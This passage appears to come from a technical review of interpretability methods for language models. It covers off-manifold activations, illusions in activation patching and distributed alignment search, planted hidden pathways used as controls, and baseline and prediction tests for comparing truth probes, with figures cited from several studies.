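Even an activation with an ordinary average, covariance and z can differ from natural ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares natural and synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. One kind of synthetic activation is a random vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, so these vectors pass every check based on those two statistics.

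They then measured each activation's norm growth, which is its norm after the next layers divided by its norm before them. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones tended to shrink at many layers. A simple threshold on this ratio separated the two with an AUC of up to 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. The AUC is the chance that a random natural activation grows more than a random synthetic one. These AUCs are from the best layer reported for each model, and the test sets had only 128 activations. At some other layers, the ratio performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.478 at layer 36 of Qwen.

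In a second test, Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through two activations, ran the points on it through several layers, and measured where neighbouring points moved apart. Between two natural activations, the layers pushed points apart along a stretch of the circle. This barrier left each activation in its own basin, a region whose points the layers keep close together. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural from Gaussian pairs with AUCs between 0.938 and 0.984. The covariance matrix contains no information about these barriers.

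The evidence is indirect for a search over tokens, because the synthetic vectors did not come from text, whereas tokens reach the probed layer through the model's earlier layers. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations and followed them through more layers, their norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations, which the researchers interpret as error correction. If the same happens with garbled text, its activation may look more ordinary at the probed layer than it did a few layers earlier, which is a reason to run the checks at earlier layers too. *TrustMix* (2026), a method for handling inputs unlike a model's training data, averages the Mahalanobis distance over several layers. In deeper networks, this detected unfamiliar inputs better than using the last layer alone.

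Adding norm growth to the checks takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations at later layers anyway. It has not been tested in this work as a way to spot garbled text, and a researcher would first have to find a layer where it separates known gibberish from ordinary statements.

### Unusual activations that still carry meaning

All the checks measure how rare an activation is relative to the reference set, and sensible text can be rare. Finlayson and colleagues found that Llama's activations for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles fell into three separate basins, with English in the largest. A correct Greek sentence would probably look like an outlier against an English reference set. Flagging it has some value, since truth probes tend to do worse on translated statements. But the sentence still has a truth value, and a probe may classify it correctly.

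Activations can also be detectably abnormal and still carry the content of the text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences in a prompt, in every layer of eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They either set a random share of the entries to zero and scaled up the rest (dropout) or added random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all the models could reach an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer simple questions about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, this range covered dropout rates from 6% to 46%.

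The questions were very easy, such as which of two sentences was about animals, so they show that the topic survived, but a truth probe needs more than that. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether a truth probe would have kept its AUC under the same disturbance.

A researcher should therefore treat an extreme total distance and an extreme z differently. A readable sentence with an unusual total distance but an ordinary z may simply concern a subject or use a language that the reference set lacks. The researcher can add a few hundred ordinary sentences of the same kind to the reference set and repeat the check. If they know which of those sentences are true, they can also measure the AUC of both probes on them. An input with an ordinary total distance and a z of 10 is more suspicious, because the search has moved it far in the one direction that separates the probes and hardly anywhere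 else. If ordinary sentences on the same subject never come near that z, the researcher should not give the input a trusted label.

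## Testing a probe direction by intervention, and the illusions it can produce

Even when an input passes every distance check, the model may not use what a probe reads. A probe is accurate as long as its score varies with truth, so it may read a by-product that has no effect on later layers while the model computes truth elsewhere. Researchers test this by changing an activation along the probe's direction and measuring how the model's output changes. Suppose raising probe A's score makes the model accept a false statement and raising probe B's score doesn't. That result alone doesn't justify keeping A, because the changed activations weren't produced by any text and may be off-manifold themselves.

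### Steering and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation:

h_new = h + αv

where v is a vector of length 1, such as a probe's weight vector divided by its length, and α sets the strength.

Activation patching takes the size of the change from a second input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation carries information about where the landmark is. Patching along a direction copies only one coordinate:

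h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here h_A is the source activation and h_B is the one that receives the patch. With h_A = (3, 1), h_B = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), the patched activation is (3, 2). Its coordinate along v comes from a real input, which steering doesn't guarantee. The whole activation can still be unnatural if no input produces a 3 together with a 2.

A researcher can take the direction from a probe or train one for the intervention. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as if a chosen variable had changed.

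### A patch that works through the wrong units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can have exactly the expected effect along a direction that does not carry the variable in ordinary use. Their smallest example is a network that takes one number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x) and returns

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value h₁ copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The value h₂ is zero for every input, but setting it to another value would change the output, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

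Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1. Patching h₃ gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the normalized sum of the disconnected and dormant directions. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although h₃ still has its old value. The inputs differ along v only because of h₁, and the patch changes the output only through h₂. Patching either h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1.

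A patch works only if its direction varies with the concept and can change the output. The example shows that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Language models have many dimensions in which such combinations can occur. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which computes a long vector and multiplies it by a matrix. The MLP adds the result to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer and that truth probes usually read. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the long vector have no effect on anything later.

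Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged about 3.5. They took each patch from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, aiming to make the model prefer the repeated name. They report the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value, so a fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average.

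Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing to this task. A later study used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
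| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP vector made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction within it removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of that direction and patched again, which cut the effect to 13.5%. The same kind of removal hardly weakened the effect of the residual direction. They also compared how widely natural activations spread along the two parts of the MLP direction. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the part that affects the output, as one would expect if the latter is nearly dormant.

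Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. A successful patch therefore doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about the task.

### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such effects as reflecting how a network distributes information. Natural activations usually vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

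To show this, they applied the removal check to h₃ in the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching with the second part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the direction that carries the signal.

That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, taking the output all the way from 1 to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The same happens with the illusory direction, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the network's single output. The check therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that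 the toy distinction is artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer lets the illusory direction play the role of h₃. In GPT-2, where the MLP output has 768 dimensions, the check does separate the two learned directions.

Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find structure. They pointed out that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for instance if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't fit these data well. The logit difference started at about 3.5, so the patch reduced it by more than 1.5, and Makelov and colleagues note that several components usually contribute to such a signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results, flipping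 about 4% of predictions in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To change a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer and may not work for any other fact.

The experiments show that a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use, but they don't show how often this happens. A large disconnected part of the direction is suspicious only if removing it destroys the effect.

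### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, often produce activations outside the natural distribution. This divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher hasn't tested.

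Both patches in the three-unit network create activations that no input produces, because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), but the mismatch is harmless because h₁ has no effect. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), and setting h₂ to 2 activates a hidden pathway.

Steering along the difference between two class averages can also do this. Researchers often use the difference between the average activations on true and false statements as a truth direction. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which three hidden units take a four-entry activation as input. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative, and the network predicts class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive.

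- Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding this difference moves both class B activations into class A. But for the first class B activation, the whole score comes from the third hidden unit, which is zero for all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if we move the changed activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations, and they conclude that the hidden pathway had caused it. But that nearest point is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network scores 0, so it doesn't count as class A. A point midway between natural activations can itself be unnatural, as with the gaps between clusters.

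They then added a context value to the network. At a value of 0.8, the first changed activation leads to a third class, C, while none of the natural activations do. A steering experiment that uses one question format can miss a side effect that appears with another format.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is that a direction can control a model's answers, but it is not acceptable if the claim is that the model represents truth along that direction.

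### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the model's own mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* solves this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they don't change the model's answers there, but an intervention can activate them. If switching off the pathways reverses the answer a successful patch produced, the patch worked through the wrong mechanism. The paper reports about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she".

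They tested whether two of the distance screens, the nearest-neighbour distance and the distance to a flat surface, could tell wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task, the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model. On the verb task, it was between 0.20 and 0.47 for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the two Pythia models. So wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

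A check on later layers worked better. It holds each neuron in those layers within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's margin for that answer disappears. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, this check had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When the pathways were spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within range, the AUC was only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations of neurons did better on some models and tasks, but not all.

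Training a direction to produce an effect makes the problem worse. When the easily visible kinds of pathway were present, 81% to 100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task got most of their margin from the pathways. On the verb task, this share was at most about 7% for GPT-2 but reached 76% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Even directions trained before the researchers planted the pathways often activated those pathways when the patch was as much as four times its normal size. Steering at high strength carries the same risk. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the pathways' share of DAS successes from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't help when training could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal.

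These planted pathways are artificial, so they can't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the few successes on the verb task depended on such neurons when the researchers barred DAS from the genuine directions. The same measure detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which planted pathways stayed within range, so the low rates in unmodified models suggest only that pathways relying on out-of-range neurons are rare.

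### Why one direction can outdo the whole activation

In GPT-2, patching the learned residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other parts together move the output the opposite way.

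Let Δ be the difference between the source and receiving activations, and let w_out hold the output's sensitivity to each entry. Patching along v then has an effect of about

(w_out·v)(v·Δ)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w_out = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changes between the two inputs. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w_out has an effect of 1.207. The effect exceeds 1 because this patch also changes the second entry, which is the same for both inputs. If w_out is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is a two-dimensional example of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

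The gain can be large. If θ is the angle between the direction of the average change and the direction that affects the output, the best single direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

This holds for small changes when all input pairs share one output direction. At the final layer, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

They trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in 14 models. With the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a more confident answer, the median effect at the final layer was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of the whole activation, DAS ended a median of 3.0% from that target. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective.

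In the six smallest models, DAS with the usual loss had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places it changed the output even though patching the whole activation there, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. The median effect at these places was only 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Makelov and colleagues had recommended the residual stream as less prone to illusions, but Tanyel and Ayvaz worked in the residual stream throughout, so using it does not rule them out.

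### Comparing two truth probes

A truth probe's training usually rewards accurate classification and takes no account of how the model responds to a patch. This removes one source of inflated effects, but leftover weights can still cause them. Return to the three-unit network and let x say whether a statement is true. Consider probes with the weights (1, k, 1). Their score is 2x for every input whatever k is, because h₂ is always zero, so k is a leftover random weight. Patching along the probe's weight vector, however, changes the output by

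2(2k + 1)/(2 + k²)

times the effect of patching all three hidden values.

| Leftover weight k | Score on natural inputs | Effect relative to the whole patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 1 |
| 1 | 2x | 2 |
| −1 | 2x | −0.67 |

The three probes always agree on natural inputs, but a researcher who ranks them by their effect on the output would prefer the second and conclude that the third reads the variable backwards. A fourth probe that reads only h₁ is just as accurate, yet patching along it has no effect. The strength of a probe's effect is therefore no evidence of how well it reads truth.

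One remedy is to change the activation in the way that ordinary text does. The least unusual move that raises a probe's score by c is

m = cΣw/(wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, as in the calculation for the gap. In the toy network, this move is along (1, 0, 1) whatever k is, so the three probes in the table have the same effect. The remedy limits what the test can reveal, though. If the scores of two probes have a correlation of 0.999 on ordinary text, their two moves are only 2.6° apart once each direction is measured in its own standard deviations. An intervention that stays natural can hardly separate probes that agree on nearly all natural text.

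The difference direction is a poor choice for steering. Subtracting the first probe in the table from the second leaves (0, 1, 0), the dormant value alone. Steering along this direction changes the output strongly, but patching along it between any two natural inputs has no effect. This suggests that the model can respond to the direction but doesn't use it on ordinary text.

For real candidate probes, suppose again that A tracks truth and B tracks common belief. The researcher asks the model whether a statement is correct and records the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". The best pairs of statements differ in only one of the two concepts. For example, "The Moon is visible from the Great Wall of China" is true and "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but many people believe both.

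The researcher patches the whole activation first. If that changes the answer, patching along A should have a similar effect, and patching along B should have little, because B's scores for the two sentences are close. This result favours A as the direction behind the model's answers, provided it holds for other statements and question wordings. The effect should also persist when later neurons stay within their natural ranges, and it should be larger than the effect of patching along random directions in which natural activations vary as much as they do along A.

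If patching along A changes the answer but patching the whole activation does not, the effect is most likely an illusion. If patching along A has several times the effect of patching the whole activation, the size of the effect reflects the angle between the probe's weights and the output direction, so researchers can't use it to rank A above B. Removing the disconnected part is harder in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that all later components ignore, and had to rely on three attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task. To do the same for truth, researchers would first have to find the corresponding heads.

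Even when patching produces no illusion, it shows only which directions affect the model's output. If the model answers according to common belief, patching along B would change its answers and patching along A, which tracks truth, would not. A researcher who keeps whichever probe controls the output better would then discard the truth probe.

### Reading a concept off the top-scoring texts

Reading the texts that score highest along a direction doesn't change any activations, but it can mislead in another way. According to Makelov and colleagues, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on an early Google language model, showed that this method can give conflicting explanations of a single neuron for different datasets. This happens because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a dataset may contain only one of them.

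A difference direction is at least as vulnerable, because it can mix a real difference between concepts with leftover weights. The same direction can seem to represent different concepts depending on which texts a researcher searches for splits. In a collection of fact-checked claims, the twenty texts with the largest gaps might all be popular myths, which would suggest that the probes differ over common belief. In a collection of novels, the top twenty might all be lines of dialogue, and in a web forum they might all be questions.

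Using several collections from the start makes this error easier to notice. It also helps to read texts with moderate gaps, since the twenty texts with the largest gaps in a collection of a million are only 0.002% of it and may have little in common with the rest. An explanation based on one collection is a guess until it correctly predicts the probes' answers on texts from another.

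## Testing whether a split follows a concept

Predicting the probes' answers on new text is the most direct test of an explanation, but a prediction can also be correct by luck, or because the new sentences share an unnoticed feature with the old ones. The six steps below can catch such cases. They are for inputs that have already passed a perplexity ceiling and the activation checks, and none of them uses a trusted label on the split input. Nobody seems to have run all six on one pair of truth probes, so the evidence for each step comes from a different study.

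### Step 1: Baseline

A search for the largest gap returns a result for any two probes. As a control, the researcher therefore runs the search on pairs of probes that cannot track different concepts, using the same perplexity ceiling and number of random starts.

The simplest way to make a baseline pair is to fit the same kind of probe to the same labels twice, changing only the random starting weights or the sample of training statements. These probes can still differ a lot, as Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes did. If the candidate probes track different concepts, the search should find clearly more splits for them than for the baseline pairs, with each gap measured in standard deviations.

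The researcher can also use refitted probes to examine a single input. If ten refitted copies of probe A all classify it as false and ten copies of probe B all classify it as true, the split comes from a lasting difference between the two probes. If the copies of A give different results, the split comes from leftover weights or from the particular training sample.

Changing only the starting weights can make this baseline useless, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty converges to the same probe from any start, so the search finds no splits. Changing the training sample avoids this, but the samples should be as large as those used to train the candidate probes, because probes trained on less data differ more from each other.

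The second kind of baseline uses shuffled labels. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which tested whether an accurate probe reveals something about the activations or has simply learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control task accuracy.

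| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags. Using a much smaller hidden layer reliably raised selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such networks, did not.

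For truth probes, the researcher can shuffle the labels of the training statements and leave the activations and test labels unchanged, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does for its own probes. To test a search, they refit both candidates to the same shuffled labels, each by its original method. With 4,096 entries per activation and a thousand statements, a weakly regularised linear probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly. The two new probes therefore agree on the training statements, just as the candidates do, but neither tracks a concept. Any splits between them show what the fitting methods produce without a concept to track.

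Two random directions would be a misleading baseline, though an easier one to set up. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models that followed a false hint use it again when they explain their answers. The hint was a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, editing activations along a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry, with all three random seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random direction for comparison, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the hint.

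Shuffling all the labels can also remove patterns that the control should keep. If most of the training statements about cities are true and most of those about animals are false, a probe can score well by recognising the topic, and full shuffling removes the link between topic and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed, and activations from earlier positions succeeded more often. It therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main probes still beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for truth probes shuffles labels within each topic.

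A good score on random labels does not always mean the probe has memorised them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts learned random word tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain a random labelling. An activation usually identifies the word, which determines the random tag. Shuffled-label probes are a useful comparison, but their scores don't show how well a probe would do without information from the activations.

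### Step 2: Repair

The researcher next rewrites the input as a plainly worded sentence with the same content and scores it with both probes. If both keep their answers, the odd wording did not cause the split. If they now agree, the wording probably caused it. If the input states nothing, the researcher can discard it.

If the probes still disagree on a clean version of the input, that is good evidence that the split follows a concept, because candidate probes rarely disagree on clean text. If they disagree on one ordinary statement in 500, they should disagree about as rarely on clean versions of artifacts, except on subjects where they disagree more often. The gap between them may well shrink, because the clean sentence lacks the wording that the search selected to widen it, so only their answers need to stay the same.

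The main danger is that the person rewriting an input chooses its meaning. "Moon wall visible naked eye" could be rewritten as the Great Wall myth, a denial of it or a question about it. Someone who has seen the scores may unconsciously pick the version that splits the probes. Two people who haven't seen them should rewrite the input separately, and the researcher should drop it if the two versions would get different labels.

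Repairing a searched input can also remove a real difference between probes. If one probe tracks truth and the other tracks how carefully a text is written, correcting the spelling removes the feature that separates them. Before discarding a split that disappears after repair, the researcher can misspell a few ordinary true statements. If the same probe classifies all of them as false, it is tracking the quality of the writing.

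### Step 3: Confidence

A split between scores of +0.2 and −0.1 shows little, because both probes are close to their thresholds and a small change of wording could reverse either answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) showed how much such cases matter in disagreements between a truth probe and a model's own answers. Some earlier researchers had taken these disagreements as signs that models lie.

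Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on yes-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). For each question, they looked at the probabilities that the probe and the model gave to the correct answer. They divided both into thirds, which gives nine cases.

| Probe's probability for the correct answer | Model below ⅓ | Model between ⅓ and ⅔ | Model above ⅔ |
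|---|---|---|---|
| Above ⅔ | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | model confabulation | agreement | heterogeneity |
| Below ⅓ | agreement | probe confabulation | probe error |

In model confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model do well on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model intends anything.

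Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and expected better prompts to change the proportions.

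The same sorting works for two candidate probes if the second probe replaces the model's answer. Without a trusted label, a researcher can't tell which probe is right, but can still require both probabilities to lie outside the middle third. A probability of ⅔ corresponds to a score of about 0.69, so one score should be above +0.69 and the other below −0.69. Two probes may still pass this test without tracking different concepts if one is simply better at science and the other at history.

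A probe's scores are meaningful only relative to the right threshold, which can change with the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a truth probe to plain statements, then applied it to statements inside a chat template. The probe still separated true from false nearly as well as one could expect, but its scores were shifted, which can turn a "false" into a "true". The researcher should therefore score a few dozen known statements in the same template and use those scores to set each probe's threshold.

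High confidence also means little on text unlike the training data, where scores can be large but uninformative. This step can therefore rule out a split but can't show that one is real.

### Step 4: Prediction

The researcher now describes the supposed difference, for example "A tracks what is true and B tracks what most people believe". They then write new natural statements and use the description to predict each probe's answer before reading any scores.

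Suppose they write 25 statements and predict both probes' answers to each one, and 41 of the 50 predictions are right. If every prediction were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least 41 right would be

[C(50, 41) + C(50, 42) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000028

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. That is about 3 in a million, but predictions about truth probes are not coin tosses. Suppose that 16 of the 25 statements are ordinary ones, such as "Cats are mammals", on which truth and common belief coincide, and that the other nine are popular myths. Two copies of probe A, both of which track truth, would also give 41 correct predictions: all 25 for the first copy and the 16 ordinary ones for the second. The description is false for these two copies, yet it scores just as well.

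Testing the description on the baseline pairs from step 1 is therefore the fairer comparison, because it shows how well the description scores on probes it doesn't fit. It also helps to use only statements on which truth and common belief conflict, and to include unpopular truths, such as "Bananas are berries" in the botanical sense, as well as myths. When two probes give the same answer to such a statement, one prediction is correct and the other is wrong, so two copies of A would score close to 25 out of 50.

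Now suppose the candidate probes score 41 out of 50 on these harder statements, and 20 baseline pairs with no probes in common score between 23 and 28. If the candidates were no different from the baseline pairs, they would come first about one time in 21. This is much weaker evidence than the 3 in a million chance calculated by treating the predictions as independent, but it allows for features that the statements share. For example, if the 50 predictions fell into ten topics of five and every topic were either all right or all wrong, at least 40 would be correct by luck about one time in 18. To show a chance below 1 in 100, the researcher needs at least 100 baseline pairs. Ten refitted probes make 45 pairs, but each probe appears in nine of them, so these pairs don't count as 45 separate tests.

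There is strong evidence that descriptions that sound right often predict badly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those that GPT-4's own check had rated best. On new sentences, neurons activated only 64% of the time when their descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons did activate. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia.

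GPT-4's check had missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". The ten excerpts would probably never include "2001", so the description would look perfect. Someone who describes a difference between probes after reading the twenty largest splits can make the same mistake, so the new statements should cover everything the description includes.

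Huang and colleagues also compared each description with randomly chosen neurons, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the two error rates. Single neurons scored 0.56 if they were the described ones and 0.00 if they were random. When a small probe was trained on 16 neurons at a time, the described neurons scored 0.73 and the random ones 0.69. The extra freedom to fit helped the random neurons much more than the described ones.

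Automated scoring of descriptions also needs a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that latents from sparse autoencoders often got similar scores whether the model was trained or had random weights. Truth probes pass this test more easily. Bao and colleagues' probes had a perfect AUC on the trained model but did little better than chance on the randomised one.

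The researcher must choose the description, the statements and the pass mark before reading any answers. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for building methods, one for choosing settings and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also argues that trying one method after another until one succeeds is itself a search. If the description fails, the researcher can write a new one but must test it on new statements.

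### Step 5: Minimal pairs

A description can predict where the probes disagree because the test statements also differ in some other way. Popular myths, for example, may be longer than ordinary statements or more often about science. The researcher therefore edits a statement so that only the supposed concept changes, and checks that the expected probe changes its answer. They then change only the length, language or punctuation, which should not change either probe's answer.

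*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applied this kind of test to two concepts that usually coincide, whether an answer is correct and whether the model considers it correct. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and film actors, and a separate prompt then asked each model whether it believed its answer. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In these cases, a probe that tracks correctness should score the correct answers higher, and a probe that tracks the model's judgement should do the opposite.

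Lu fitted a direction to correctness labels alone in one subject and tested it in the other. In all eight tests, it ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu then separated the effects of correctness and the model's own judgement. The direction for the model's judgement carried over to the other subject every time, with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The direction for correctness had AUCs between 0.167 and 0.441, so it usually reversed the expected ranking.

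These differences persisted when Lu removed the effects of answer length and answer probability from the scores, and when Lu compared only answers of matched length. They were also larger than the differences produced by random directions or directions from shuffled labels. Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes wrongly, and only high-confidence judgements, so the study doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

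The activations may still contain information about correctness despite the low AUCs. In a toy example, suppose that being correct adds (1, 0) to the activation and being endorsed adds (2, 1). The difference between a correct but rejected answer and a wrong but endorsed one is then (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0), the direction for correctness, scores the correct answer 1 lower than the wrong one, but a probe with weights (1, −2) scores it 1 higher because endorsement doesn't affect its score. Lu's directions are differences between averages, which don't correct for endorsement in this way.

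You can rarely change one concept without changing something else. Replacing a popular myth with an obscure falsehood, for example, also makes the sentence less familiar to the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It also found that its truth probe was nearly at right angles to a probe that separates claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false even then.

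Splits that fail the other half of the test need some judgement. A split that disappears when someone adds a comma is probably an artifact, but one that disappears when the statement is translated into French may be real, because truth probes tend to get worse on translations. Negation is a bad edit to use unless the researcher is testing it on purpose, since it can reverse a probe's answers.

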